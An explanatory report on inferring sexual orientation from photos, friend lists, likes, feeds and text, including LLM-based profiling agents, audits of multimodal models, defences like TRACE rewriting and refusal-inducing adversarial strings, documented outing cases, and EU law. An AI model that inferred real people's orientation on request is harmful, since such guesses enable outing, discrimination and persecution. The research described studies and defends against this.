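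Cox and colleagues asked participants to judge whether men were gay from what looked like social media profiles. Participants who were told that science supports gaydar relied on stereotypical cues, such as an interest in fashion or theatre, much more than a control group did, while those who were told that gaydar is just stereotyping relied on them much less. An official who believes that a model has been scientifically validated might likewise be more willing to act on its guesses.

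Someone the model wrongly flags may not be able to correct the mistake by stating their orientation. *Even fact will not change first impressions* (2014), a press release about work by the psychologist Nicholas Rule, describes a study in which participants learned whether each person was gay or straight. They still generally categorised people by how they looked, even when appearance contradicted what they had learned.

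Uncertainty can also give prejudiced people an excuse. In another of Cox and colleagues' experiments, participants played a game that involved giving electric shocks to a man in another room. They knew one thing about him, either that he was gay or that he liked shopping. Participants who were prejudiced but wanted to hide it tended not to shock the man they knew was gay, but gave extremely strong shocks to the man who liked shopping. Cox and colleagues argue that these participants could deny thinking the man who liked shopping was gay. An employer who turns away an applicant because of a model's score could make the same denial, whether or not the score was right.

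## What can be inferred from likes, friendships, viewing and writing?

Researchers were inferring orientation from Facebook data years before the face study. For a class on internet law and ethics in 2007, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program that used men's lists of friends to guess whether the men were gay. Their article about it, *Gaydar*, appeared in 2009 in *First Monday*, a peer-reviewed online journal (volume 14, number 10). The study was small, but unlike the face studies, it included a check on men who had not declared an orientation.

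### Friends

Jernigan and Mistree analysed 4,080 profiles from MIT's Facebook network. They belonged to the network, so they could see friend lists hidden from outsiders (Marcus, 2009, *‘Too much information’*). Their labels for sexual orientation came from Facebook's "interested in" field. In their training group, 1,544 men had declared themselves straight, 33 gay and 21 bisexual (Johnson, 2009, *Project ‘Gaydar’*, Boston Globe).

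The program relied on people's tendency to befriend others like themselves. It calculated the percentage of a man's friends who identified as gay men and used logistic regression to predict his sexual orientation from that percentage. Gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men on average, according to the statistics blog FlowingData.

The students then ran the program on 947 men who had left the field blank. They privately knew that ten of these men were gay, and the program predicted that all ten were. It was less successful with lesbians and bisexual people.

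The program identified all ten men, but with so few men the true recall could be as low as about 69%. The check also cannot measure precision, because the students could not find out whether the other 937 men were gay. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would have picked out 47 straight men along with the ten gay ones. The students knew about the ten only because those men had told somebody, and men who are out to fellow students probably have more openly gay friends than men who have told nobody. The result is therefore some evidence that a model can work on men who leave a profile field blank, but not that it can find men who are out to no one.

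Friend lists also differ from photographs because other people supply the revealing information. A man who keeps his own profile empty still can't stop his friends from declaring their orientation. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, told Marcus that people should hide their lists. This helps only partly, because the connection still appears on any friend's public list.

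### Likes

The larger study was Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), the paper on likes that Howard credits with helping to change Facebook's default settings. It used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a personality-test app on Facebook and had an average of 170 likes each, for anything from bands to jokes. The researchers labelled people interested only in their own sex as homosexual (4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women) and people interested in the opposite sex as heterosexual. The paper does not make clear how the researchers handled people who had ticked both.

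The AUC was 0.75 for women and 0.88 for men. The figure for men was higher than the face classifier's with one photograph. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that found half of the gay men would also flag about 5% of the straight men. With 4.3% of men gay, about a third of those flagged would be gay.

Pages about being gay contributed little to the model's accuracy. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an openly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or "I love Being Gay". Even if no straight man had liked one, a model that used only those pages would have had an AUC of at most 0.525. The rest of the accuracy came from popular pages that each added a little information. Liking Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives* was moderately indicative of being gay. Among men, liking the musical *Wicked* was a good predictor of being gay, and liking the rap group Wu-Tang Clan was a good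 predictor of being straight.

The face study's Facebook test included only men who had liked at least two openly gay pages. If the two studies used similar pages, the test covered fewer than one in twenty of the gay men who had declared their orientation on Facebook.

Kosinski and colleagues warned that avoiding explicitly gay content might not be enough to keep one's orientation private. Their results make this plausible but don't test it. The gay users who liked Britney Spears but no gay pages had stated on their profiles whom they were interested in, so they were not hiding their orientation. A man who was hiding his might have avoided liking *Wicked* as well, because likes were public by default at the time. He would have found it hard to imitate a straight man's likes, though, since one of the strongest predictors that a man was straight was liking a page called "Being Confused After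 Waking Up From Naps".

The researchers expected similar results from search queries, browsing histories and purchases. These records could reveal more than likes about people who are not out, because a man may search in private for things he would never like in public. The companies that hold such records are better able to infer his orientation than a stranger looking at his profile.

### How a feed can respond to orientation without a label

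Kosinski and colleagues used a two-step method, and only the second step involved labels. They started with a table that had a row for every user and a column for every page, and compressed it with singular value decomposition, the technique later used in the face study. This finds pages that the same people tend to like, and for the orientation model it left 30 numbers per user. A logistic regression then matched those numbers to the orientation that users had declared. If gay and straight users like different pages, the numbers already reflect that difference before any labels are added.

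Many recommendation systems carry out a version of the first step and then predict what each person will watch. In an invented example, a video app describes every viewer and every video with two numbers. It predicts a viewer's interest in a video by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the two products. A new viewer starts at (0.2, 0.1), and a video by a lesbian comedian is at (0.1, 0.9), so the predicted interest is 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11. After the viewer lingers on two coming-out stories, the app raises her second number to 0.7. Her predicted interest in the comedian's video rises to 0.02 + 0.63 = 0.65, and the video appears in her feed.

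The app's second number has no name and reflects only which videos hold the same people's attention, so the app has not recorded that she is a lesbian. A straight woman whose sister has just come out might linger on the same stories and get the same feed. But even if an app never asks users about their orientation, someone could still train a classifier to infer it from numbers like these, which is the attack Feng and colleagues tried to block.

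In July 2026 several outlets, including The Advocate in *The first one to know you're gay?* (2026), reported that TikTok's feed seemed to identify users as gay before they realised it themselves. The reports were based on a study in *Gender, Place & Culture* led by Justin Ellis of the University of Newcastle in Australia, which used in-depth interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60 in two Australian cities. According to the university's *'Outed' by the algorithm* (2026), several participants said the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. They described feeds that filled rapidly with LGBTQ+ videos after a few likes, follows or pauses.

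In interviews about feeds that can reveal a user's sexual orientation, some participants found the experience validating, while others found it frightening, particularly in public. A feed can out someone if another passenger on a bus sees the screen. Participants protected themselves with privacy settings, multiple accounts and browsing without posting. One participant, a 25-year-old lesbian, had used a profile with no identifying details while she worked out her identity.

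The study can't show how accurate the feed is. Everyone interviewed was LGBTQ+, so the study leaves out any straight people who were shown the same videos, scrolled past and forgot them. The participants were also looking back, and a video that meant little at the time may seem significant after someone has come out.

Even if their memories are right, the feed may have responded to same-sex attraction rather than to an identity. Many people feel that attraction without identifying as gay, and it could affect what they pay attention to, which the system measures. The videos may also have helped some viewers recognise the attraction. For a better test, researchers could collect viewing histories from straight and LGBTQ+ volunteers, along with the date when each LGBTQ+ volunteer first thought of themselves that way. They could then count how often a feed changed before that date, and how often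 the same change occurred for people who still consider themselves straight.

### Guessing from ordinary text and pictures

All the classifiers described so far needed labelled examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can guess a person's orientation without anyone collecting such examples for the purpose. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Information about who writes a comment helps predict how it continues, so the model learns associations between what people write and who they are. Someone can use these associations just by pasting in a person's posts and asking about the author.

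In one invented comment used in this research, the writer found turning 30 easy and thought that "folks respected me driving them around more". A language model can infer that the writer is probably a taxi driver, though the comment names no job. Another writer took up photography after "countless travel snaps by my wife". If other comments suggest that this writer is a woman, a model could infer that she is lesbian or bisexual.

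Vision-language models do the same with pictures. They convert images and words into the same kind of internal numbers, so a user can ask about photographs and captions together. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 of these models on 36 private attributes, though its conclusions give no separate figure for orientation. It found that the risk came mainly from the models' ability to reason about the content of images, more than from their ability to recognise it. For example, a model can connect a flag on a wall in one picture with a face in another and a name in a third.

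Language models make profiling much cheaper. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model plans the work, another downloads a user's posts, a third extracts personal details and a fourth resolves contradictions. It worked over 120 times faster than human profilers and cost a fiftieth as much, and its operator needs no expertise in profiling. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that privacy researchers have the wrong priorities. They put the cost of gathering scattered public facts about a person, such as a transgender person's former name, at under a dollar. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they reviewed, fewer than 8% dealt with this kind of search, with inference or with leaks by AI agents.

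The need for labelled data used to limit where anyone could build such a model. In a country where hardly anyone dares to declare a same-sex interest online, there would be few local profiles to train a classifier on. A language model will still produce a guess, based largely on associations from other places, but without local labels the operator cannot measure how often the guesses are wrong.

### What the recent audits measured

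Several research teams tested these abilities in 2025 and 2026. Du and colleagues ran their system on real Reddit and Twitter accounts. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six leading models the posts and pictures of more than 500 invented people. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used a model to turn Reddit comments into numbers, then trained simple classifiers on those numbers. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether recipients of messages that AI assistants wrote for their users could guess things the assistants had not stated. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) came closest to inferring orientation in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, part of a project on hate speech.

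| Audit | Was orientation tested? | Source of the "true" answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, Reddit test | Not scored separately | Two of the researchers judged the inferences | All sampled inferences made with high confidence judged correct |
| Li and colleagues | No | Invented profiles | Best model scored 99.8 out of 100 for sex |
| Agarwalla and Sayer | Attributes named are personality type, country and gender | Tags attached to the comments' authors | Often better than a naive guess |
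| Huang and colleagues | No | Invented people | Health, religion or finances guessable in 16–37% of cases |
| Tedeschini and Fasulo | Loosely, as LGBTQ+ "affiliation" | Another model's guesses | 75–79% agreement |

None of these results measures how often a language model correctly predicts a person's orientation. Only one project had a model predict something close to orientation, and it had no true answers to compare the predictions with.

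Tedeschini and Fasulo wanted to help software distinguish slurs used as insults from slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, to classify whether a tweet's author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community, based on the tweet and the author's profile. The model classified the author this way for about 40% of 1,962 tweets in Italian and Spanish. This percentage can't be generalized to Twitter users as a whole, because every tweet contained an LGBTQ+-related term.

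Tedeschini and Fasulo then trained smaller models to reproduce DeepSeek's answers, with an accuracy of 75% in Italian and 79% in Spanish. Always answering "no" would have scored about 60%. The accuracy measures only how well the smaller models imitate DeepSeek. If DeepSeek took a straight ally for a gay man, a model that did the same would be marked correct. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge this and treat the labels as clues about context, not as facts about people. The labels did not improve the detection of reclaimed slurs.

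In Du and colleagues' Reddit test, two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the system's inferences and counted one as correct only if both agreed. Every inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence passed, and these made up 98% of the total. This is strong evidence that the system rarely invents details. But the users were pseudonymous, so the researchers could judge only what the posts implied, not whether it was true of the writers. If a straight man's posts made him sound gay, the system and the researchers could easily make the same mistake. Their second test, on Twitter, used verified figures and people with public profiles, whose details could be looked up. A similar test of orientation would cover only people who are already out.

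With invented profiles, by contrast, the correct answers are certain, but only because somebody made them up. Li and colleagues had language models invent people and write their posts. Other models then inferred the people's attributes from the posts. Two models graded the inferences, including GPT-4o, which was also being tested. If the profiles had included orientation, the test would have rewarded stereotypes, because one model would have written a gay man's posts based on its associations with gay men, and another would have scored well by having the same associations. The researchers also tried models on real pictures and text from Reddit, but the results were so inconsistent that they gave up on evaluating them systematically. They blamed this on the lack of a fixed list of attributes to look for.

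Huang and colleagues studied a different danger, that a person's own assistant might reveal sensitive facts about them. An assistant booking a hotel for somebody with diabetes might request a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning the illness. The researchers gave each assistant five attempts at every task and had a separate language model make three guesses from each reply. They counted a case if any guess was right, then subtracted the rate of correct guesses for assistants that had no sensitive information. When told to protect privacy, three of the five assistants stated the sensitive fact outright in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guesser still worked it out in 16% to 25%. An assistant that asked for one double bed for two men could reveal their orientation in the same way, though the study didn't test this.

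### Can people protect what they write?

Removing the obvious clue from a text before posting it may leave others, as can happen when masking a face in a photograph. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) measured how well people rewrite text to hide personal attributes. They showed 240 American adults short comments from SynthPAI, a collection of invented posts labelled with eight attributes, including sex and relationship status but not orientation. Participants were only slightly better than chance at spotting what a language model could infer. The researchers then told them which attribute to hide and asked them to rewrite the comment without changing its meaning.

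The rewrites stopped the inference 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same task, stopped it 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, stopped it 24% of the time when it replaced those details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. Changing "my wife" to "a family member", for example, did not stop a model from inferring that the writer was married.

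Wang and colleagues also compared strategies in a sample of 124 rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common and the least effective, working in 37% of cases, because people changed the wording but left the clue. Replacing a specific detail with a general one, such as "MBA" with "my degree", worked in 67%. Adding ambiguity worked in 71%, but only 14 rewrites used it. The figures are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how well each one works, because the researchers chose about as many successful rewrites as failures.

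Automatic rewriting works better when it targets the words that reveal information about the writer. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that finds the words to which a language model pays most attention when guessing an attribute. TRACE also prompts a model to explain its guess step by step. A second model then rewrites the revealing parts, and the process repeats. The paper also describes RPS, a method for making models refuse to guess. RPS leaves the text unchanged and adds a short string of characters, chosen so that a model asked about the author will begin its answer with something like "I cannot". The table shows how often models inferred attributes correctly from invented comments.

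| Model making the inference | No defence | Rewritten with TRACE | Refusal induced with RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 54% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 27% | not available |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 24% | not available |

Rewriting cut accuracy by more than half on every model in the table. An earlier rewriting method did slightly better than TRACE against GPT-4o, at 26%, so the gain over older tools is uncertain. The near-perfect results for refusals come partly from counting every refusal as a failure for the attacker. An attacker who guessed at random whenever a model refused would still be right about 13% to 18% of the time. The method also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies don't provide for closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Qwen2.5, an open model, tended to answer after initially refusing, so the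 researchers chose strings that pushed it towards a wrong answer, which reduced its accuracy from 58% to 10%.

These experiments did not include orientation either, and the results for other attributes show why it would need a measure other than accuracy. Against Llama 2 (13B), TRACE reduced accuracy from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 79% to 53% for gender. Random guessing is nearly always wrong when there are many possible cities but right about half the time when there are two genders, so 53% may mean that hardly any information about gender was left. Accuracy would be even more misleading for orientation, because a model that always answered "straight" would usually be right. A useful test would have to report AUC instead.

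AI companies could have their models refuse such requests, which would protect people who have never heard of these tools. But Yan and colleagues report that ordinary requests to infer personal attributes do not trigger refusals, because they look harmless, unlike a request for bomb-making instructions. A company's usage rules may forbid the request, but if the model answers anyway, the company can enforce those rules only if it notices. Developers also can't simply remove the ability, because it depends on the same reasoning that makes the models useful for other work.

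## How could such inferences be used against people, and what has happened so far?

In their 2013 paper on Facebook likes, Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could threaten a person's "well-being, freedom, or even life". Hagendorff quotes the warning when he asks whether researchers should publish such work at all. The danger is greatest where sex between people of the same sex is a crime.

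### Where same-sex acts are a crime

ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, keeps the most widely cited count of United Nations member states that criminalise consensual same-sex acts. Its *Pride Month* put the number at 65 in June 2026. According to THE GAY UK's *Where Is It Still Illegal to Be Gay in 2026?* (2026), the total includes countries where authorities prosecute people under other laws.

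Two countries have changed their laws since that count. Niger criminalized homosexuality in a new penal code that took effect on 11 June, with prison terms of five to ten years (Associated Press, *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality*, 2026). On 10 November, the London court that hears final appeals from Trinidad and Tobago struck down that country's ban on gay sex (ABC News, *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime*, 2026). These changes offset each other, so the total should still be 65. Colin Stewart, a journalist who keeps a separate list, also counted 65 countries in November, down from more than 90 at the start of the 2000s (*Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*, 2026).

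Seven UN member states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts, and in five more the law is unclear, according to the ILGA World figures in GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew*. THE GAY UK lists the seven as Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Uganda and Yemen, and the five as Afghanistan, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia and the United Arab Emirates. Nigeria's death penalty applies only in 12 northern states, and Uganda's applies only to the offence of "aggravated homosexuality". Brunei and Mauritania have moratoriums on executions.

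Governments can also persecute gay people without such a law. Russia does not ban gay sex, but it has declared the LGBTI movement "extremist", and ILGA World reports dozens of raids on clubs there. Same-sex acts are also legal in Turkey, but in September 2026 the authorities targeted 162 people in raids and blocked LGBTQ+ websites (Stewart (2026), in *Turkey*).

### What each kind of abuser would need

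Most of these laws punish acts, and a model's score is not evidence of an act. Police could still use scores to decide whom to stop and whose phone to search for evidence. They would need photographs or posts from many people whose names they knew. Many governments already hold identity-card or passport photographs of nearly every adult, though nobody has shown that a classifier trained on dating profiles would work on them. One successful search could also lead to many arrests. The Associated Press reports that in Niger the penalties extend to anyone who organises, officiates at or witnesses a same-sex wedding.

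Blackmailers need evidence that is hard to deny, such as a chat, a photograph or a video, so a model's score is of little direct use to them. They often get such evidence through entrapment, posing as a possible partner until the victim sends or does something compromising. A model could help them choose whom to approach, including people who have never joined a dating app. If it guessed wrong, they would only have sent a few messages that got no reply.

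Parents and employers need the least data. They are usually interested in one person, and they often already have that person's photographs or can read their posts. They also no longer need technical skill. In 2019 Hagendorff predicted that ready-made products would steadily reduce the expertise needed for misuse, a trend he calls "deskilling". Anyone can now paste someone's posts into a chatbot and ask about the writer's sexual orientation. The answer may be little better than a guess, but a parent who is already suspicious may treat it as confirmation. A teenager could then lose their home, and an adult could lose their job or their children.

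Employers, landlords, lenders and insurers could use these inferences to reject people without revealing their orientation to anyone else. They might also discriminate unintentionally. If a company trains screening software on its past hiring decisions, and its managers used to reject applicants who seemed gay, the software can learn to score applicants lower for the same signs, even though the data doesn't record orientation. Applicants see only the rejection, so they have no reason to suspect a model was involved.

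Advertising platforms sort users into groups by inferred interests and sell access to each group, so an advertiser can prevent gay people from seeing advertisements for jobs or flats. An advertisement can also reveal the platform's inference to the advertiser. If an advertiser shows an advertisement only to men whom the platform has grouped as gay, it learns that anyone who clicks is in that group. If he then enters his name on the advertiser's website, the advertiser can store his name alongside that inference.

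### Data that people disclosed themselves

In most documented cases, the victims had supplied the data themselves, usually to someone they believed was also gay. Human Rights Watch's *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (2023) opens with Yazid, a 27-year-old gay man from Egypt. Police held him overnight in a tiny room without food or water. When they came back with a police report, he saw that one of the officers was the man he had met on Grindr, a dating app for gay men. They beat him until he signed papers admitting to "practicing debauchery".

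A Human Rights Watch report on Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Tunisia draws on 120 interviews, 90 of them with LGBTQ+ people, according to Xtra Magazine's *New report describes ‘harrowing’ consequences of digital targeting of LGBTQ+ people*. Human Rights Watch found that security forces in the region had entrapped people on dating apps and social media, extorted money from them and outed them. The authorities also used illegitimately obtained photographs and chats as evidence in prosecutions. The interviews are good evidence of how this happens but can't show how often, since the researchers sought out people who had been targeted.

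Criminals use the same method as the police. In June 2026, Malaysian police arrested five men accused of using fake Grindr profiles to rob gay men (Tom Hutt-Dixon, *Five men arrested accused of targeting gay men through Grindr*, PinkNews, 2026). The same month, a gang of seven in India allegedly lured a man through a gay dating app, beat and stripped him, and extorted 31,000 rupees, about £270 (Hutt-Dixon, *Gay dating app used to extort Indian man in 'honeytrap' attack*, 2026). In November, police near Hyderabad described a similar gang, whose members allegedly filmed victims who had nothing worth stealing and demanded money later (Deccan Chronicle, *Kushaiguda Police Bust Gang Using Gay Dating App To Lure & Rob Men*, 2026). Graeme Watson collected further allegations from three countries that autumn in *Attacks on gay men via dating apps continue around the globe* (2026).

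India's Supreme Court legalised gay sex in 2018, so the main threat in the Indian cases was probably exposure to family, neighbours or employers rather than arrest. In Malaysia, where gay sex is still a crime, a man who reports such a robbery risks incriminating himself. The cases that reach the news are therefore probably a small share of the total.

Sometimes one person reveals another's sexual orientation without meaning to. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the president of a queer choir at the University of Texas had added a new member to the choir's Facebook group. Facebook automatically notified the student's friends, including her father, from whom she had hidden her orientation.

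### Leaked data

Dating services hold information about many people that a blackmailer could use. In 2021 a hacking group called Black Shadow broke into the company that hosted Atraf, an Israeli LGBTQ dating service, and demanded $1 million. When it was not paid, it published users' details, including their orientation and, for some, their HIV status.

A company can also expose its users through carelessness. In March 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews found about 1.5 million images from five dating apps, some for LGBTQ people, stored online without a password. Many were explicit, and some came from private messages. The developer fixed the flaw but could not rule out that someone else had already copied the images.

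Leaks of this kind are more dangerous to the people affected than a classifier's output would be. The records contain what people told the service themselves, often with a face or an email address attached, so they would be hard to deny. They could also be used to train a classifier. In a country where few people declare their orientation publicly, stolen profiles would supply local labels that a developer would otherwise lack.

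### The priest and the app data

The best-documented case of outing with bought data involves Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, who was general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. He resigned on 20 July 2021, the day the Catholic news site The Pillar published *Pillar Investigates* (2021). The site had obtained "commercially available records of app signal data" and linked one phone in the records to Burrill. According to The Pillar, the phone had sent signals from Grindr almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020, including from his office and his residence (reported in Philadelphia Gay News, *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns after being outed* (2021)). Some privacy experts could not recall an earlier case like it (Boorstein, Iati and Shin (2021), in *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns*).

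Two years later, a *Washington Post* investigation by Boorstein and Kelly (2023) described a much larger project. Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, a nonprofit in Denver, had spent at least $4 million and approached more than a dozen bishops with data on priests' use of dating apps. Some of the men behind the project had also been involved in outing Burrill.

The data came from the market for online advertising. When an app has a space to fill, an exchange offers it to advertisers in a rapid auction, and the offer can include the phone's location and an identifying number. Data brokers collected these details and sold them. The records contained no names, so the group had to work out whose phones they described:

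1. It looked for phones that had used a dating app at a church building, such as one that spent several nights at a priest's residence or was active for several days in a row at a seminary.
2. It followed those phones to other places and compared the addresses with public information.
3. Its president took the results to bishops, who knew where their priests lived and worked and could match phones to people.

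An orientation classifier starts with a known person and guesses their orientation, whereas the Denver group started with records from a gay dating app and worked out whose they were. The group's data was stronger evidence than a classifier's score, but as Boorstein and Kelly point out, it showed when and where somebody used an app, not whether they talked to or met anyone. The Pillar nonetheless accused Burrill of "serial sexual misconduct".

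The group's president, Jayd Henricks, wrote that the project was about behaviour that harms people, not about whether priests were straight or gay. People familiar with it told the *Post* that the organisers had focused on gay priests. A classifier would have cost far less, since many parishes put photographs of their clergy online. It might have been fairly precise, because several experts estimate that a third of US priests are gay, a much higher share than in the general population. But a bishop could not have used it to find out whether a priest was keeping his promise of celibacy.

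Burrill's resignation is the only one known to have followed, and his bishop returned him to parish work in 2022. Other effects are harder to trace. One person familiar with the project said that priests might miss promotions or be retired early without knowing why. Discrimination based on a model's score would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

Grindr told the *Post* that it stopped sharing location data in early 2020, and other apps have made similar changes. Those changes do not affect data that brokers had already sold.

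### Inferences from films and advertisements

Fewer cases have involved inference, and none is as clear as Burrill's. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from nearly half a million subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's whole record. In 2009 a mother who said she was a lesbian and not out sued Netflix, arguing that her viewing could reveal her orientation. The following year Netflix cancelled a second contest and settled the lawsuit, so the case never established whether anyone had identified her or guessed her orientation.

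Advertising has produced better evidence, because researchers can observe it from outside. In *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (2010), Guha, Cheng and Francis compared the ads Facebook showed to profiles that differed in whom the user was interested in. They found an ad for a nursing degree that was shown only to gay men, although nothing in its text suggested this. A man who clicked it would have unknowingly disclosed his orientation to the college. In that experiment the orientation came from a profile field, so the advertiser received a label that the user had declared to Facebook but not to the college.

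Facebook later built advertising audiences from what people did on and off the site. Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018), in *Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes*, estimated that it had assigned potentially sensitive interests to 73% of its users in the European Union. Advertisers could choose "Homosexuality" as one of these interests. Facebook answered such criticism by saying that an interest in a subject is not a personal characteristic. This is true, since a journalist or the parent of a gay teenager might well be in the category, but a hostile reader of the list would be unlikely to make that distinction. Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed many such targeting options in 2022.

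These categories are the closest example of a company inferring orientation on a large scale and selling access to the result. They show that the technique was commercially routine, but not that an advertiser used it to harm a particular person.

### Has anyone used an orientation classifier?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a state or company targeting individuals with a classifier trained to infer sexual orientation. The harms listed in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) include "claims of an AI 'gaydar'" and attempts to develop one, which are weaker evidence than actual use would be. The paper also mentions the use of geolocation data to target clinics for transgender people.

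No case has been confirmed in the more than nine years since the face study appeared, which is some evidence against widespread and open use. A simple explanation is that easier methods exist. The police who arrested Yazid needed only a phone and a false profile, and the Denver group could buy its data. Both methods show what somebody did or wrote, which is more useful in a courtroom or a bishop's office than a probability.

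It is much weaker evidence against secret use. Yazid learned how the police had found him because he recognised the officer. If a model had first been used to put his name on a list, he would have had no way of knowing. Reports of the Turkish raids do not explain how the authorities chose the 162 people. An employer who used a score, or a company that sold one, would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

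The cases so far also don't show who would be at risk if classifiers came into use. Almost everyone in them had used a dating app or told somebody. People who have done neither have had some protection because there was little data about them to steal or buy. A classifier would threaten that protection if it worked on people who are not out, which nobody has tested properly. Classifiers could also become more attractive if dating apps share less data or if people leave the apps because governments block them, since a state that wants to find gay people would then have fewer easy methods. ILGA World reports that Malaysia has blocked several apps' websites.

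### When an authority decides that someone is not gay

Officials can also do harm by refusing to believe a person who says they are gay. This matters most in asylum cases. Someone who flees a country because of their orientation must persuade officials that they are gay, but has usually spent years avoiding anything that could serve as proof. If they fail, officials may send them back to face prison or worse.

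Some European countries have tried to measure orientation directly. Until about 2010, Czech officials sent some asylum applicants for phallometric testing, in which a device records a man's physical arousal while he looks at pornography. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency criticised the practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out such tests in 2014, in a case about three men seeking asylum in the Netherlands (A, B and C, C-148/13 to C-150/13). It also ruled out detailed questions about sexual practices and films of applicants having sex, and held that officials may not disbelieve applicants merely because they did not mention their orientation at the first opportunity.

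The same court considered psychological tests of sexual orientation in F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal (C-473/16), which it decided on 25 January 2018. F, a Nigerian man, had applied for asylum in Hungary in 2015, saying that he feared persecution because he was gay. The Hungarian authorities found no fundamental contradictions in his account, but they rejected his application because a psychologist's report could not confirm his orientation. The psychologist had asked him to draw a person in the rain, to say what he saw in inkblots (the Rorschach test), and to pick the faces he liked and disliked from a set of portraits (the Szondi test). These are projective tests, which are based on the idea that people's responses to ambiguous material reveal their personality.

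The court held that officials may not use a report based on projective personality tests to assess an applicant's orientation. Its main reasons were:

- **Consent.** F had formally agreed to the tests, but an applicant whose future depends on the outcome is under pressure and does not agree freely.
- **Privacy.** The tests are a serious interference with private life because they are meant to give an insight into its most intimate aspects.
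- **Reliability.** An expert's method must be sufficiently reliable by the standards of the international scientific community, and the governments and the European Commission had disputed whether these tests were.
- **Necessity.** Trained officials can judge whether an account is consistent and plausible without such a report.

Under the ruling, officials may still order an expert report if its methods respect the applicant's fundamental rights, but they may not treat its conclusions as binding or base their decision on the report alone.

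Most of the court's reasoning would also apply to a classifier that scored an applicant's photograph, although the court did not consider machine learning. The applicant would be under the same pressure to agree, and the official would be looking for the same intimate fact. Reliability would be a particular problem, because the more serious mistake here is to classify a gay applicant as straight. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants are gay and that a classifier is right about 73% of both groups, roughly what an AUC of 0.81 allows. It would classify about 36 people as straight, and about 22 of them would be gay. The number of gay applicants misclassified could well be higher, since asylum seekers from countries that punish gay sex are likely to have learned to hide the signs such a model detects.

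## What do current laws and company rules forbid?

The European Union's AI Act bans some models that infer sexual orientation. Most other rules restrict the data these models use or what companies may do with the results. The strictest rules apply to models that infer orientation from faces, although models can also infer it from likes, friends or writing.

### The EU's ban

Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by data about their bodies, such as images of their faces. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, forbids marketing, putting into service or using a system that does this to individuals in order to infer their sexual orientation or sex life. The same ban covers inferences about race, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics and whether someone belongs to a trade union.

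The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles on the Act's prohibitions, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The series describes supervision as highly fragmented, because each member state designates its own authorities. No authority appears to have announced a fine under this ban.

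On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. One of its examples of a forbidden system infers people's sexual orientation from their photographs and uses the result to target advertisements. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives nearly the same example in *Prohibited practices*. The guidelines also treat as forbidden a system that only "claims to infer" someone's religion from their face or tattoos, so a company could not defend an orientation classifier by showing that it doesn't work.

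### Testing the ban on three cases

The Future of Privacy Forum lists five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: someone must market, put into service or use an AI system; it must be a biometric categorisation system; it must categorise individuals; it must do so from their biometric data; and it must infer one of the listed traits. An employer's system would meet all five if it ran a classifier like Wang and Kosinski's on photographs of job applicants.

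A developer might dispute whether a system meets the fourth condition, because the ban doesn't cover categorising people by clothing, accessories or social media activity. The face classifiers seem to have used some information of this kind. A system trained only on the borders of photographs, like one of Dawei Wang's, might fall outside the ban, but it would have little practical use. A system that analyses the whole face should be covered even if much of its accuracy comes from glasses or lighting.

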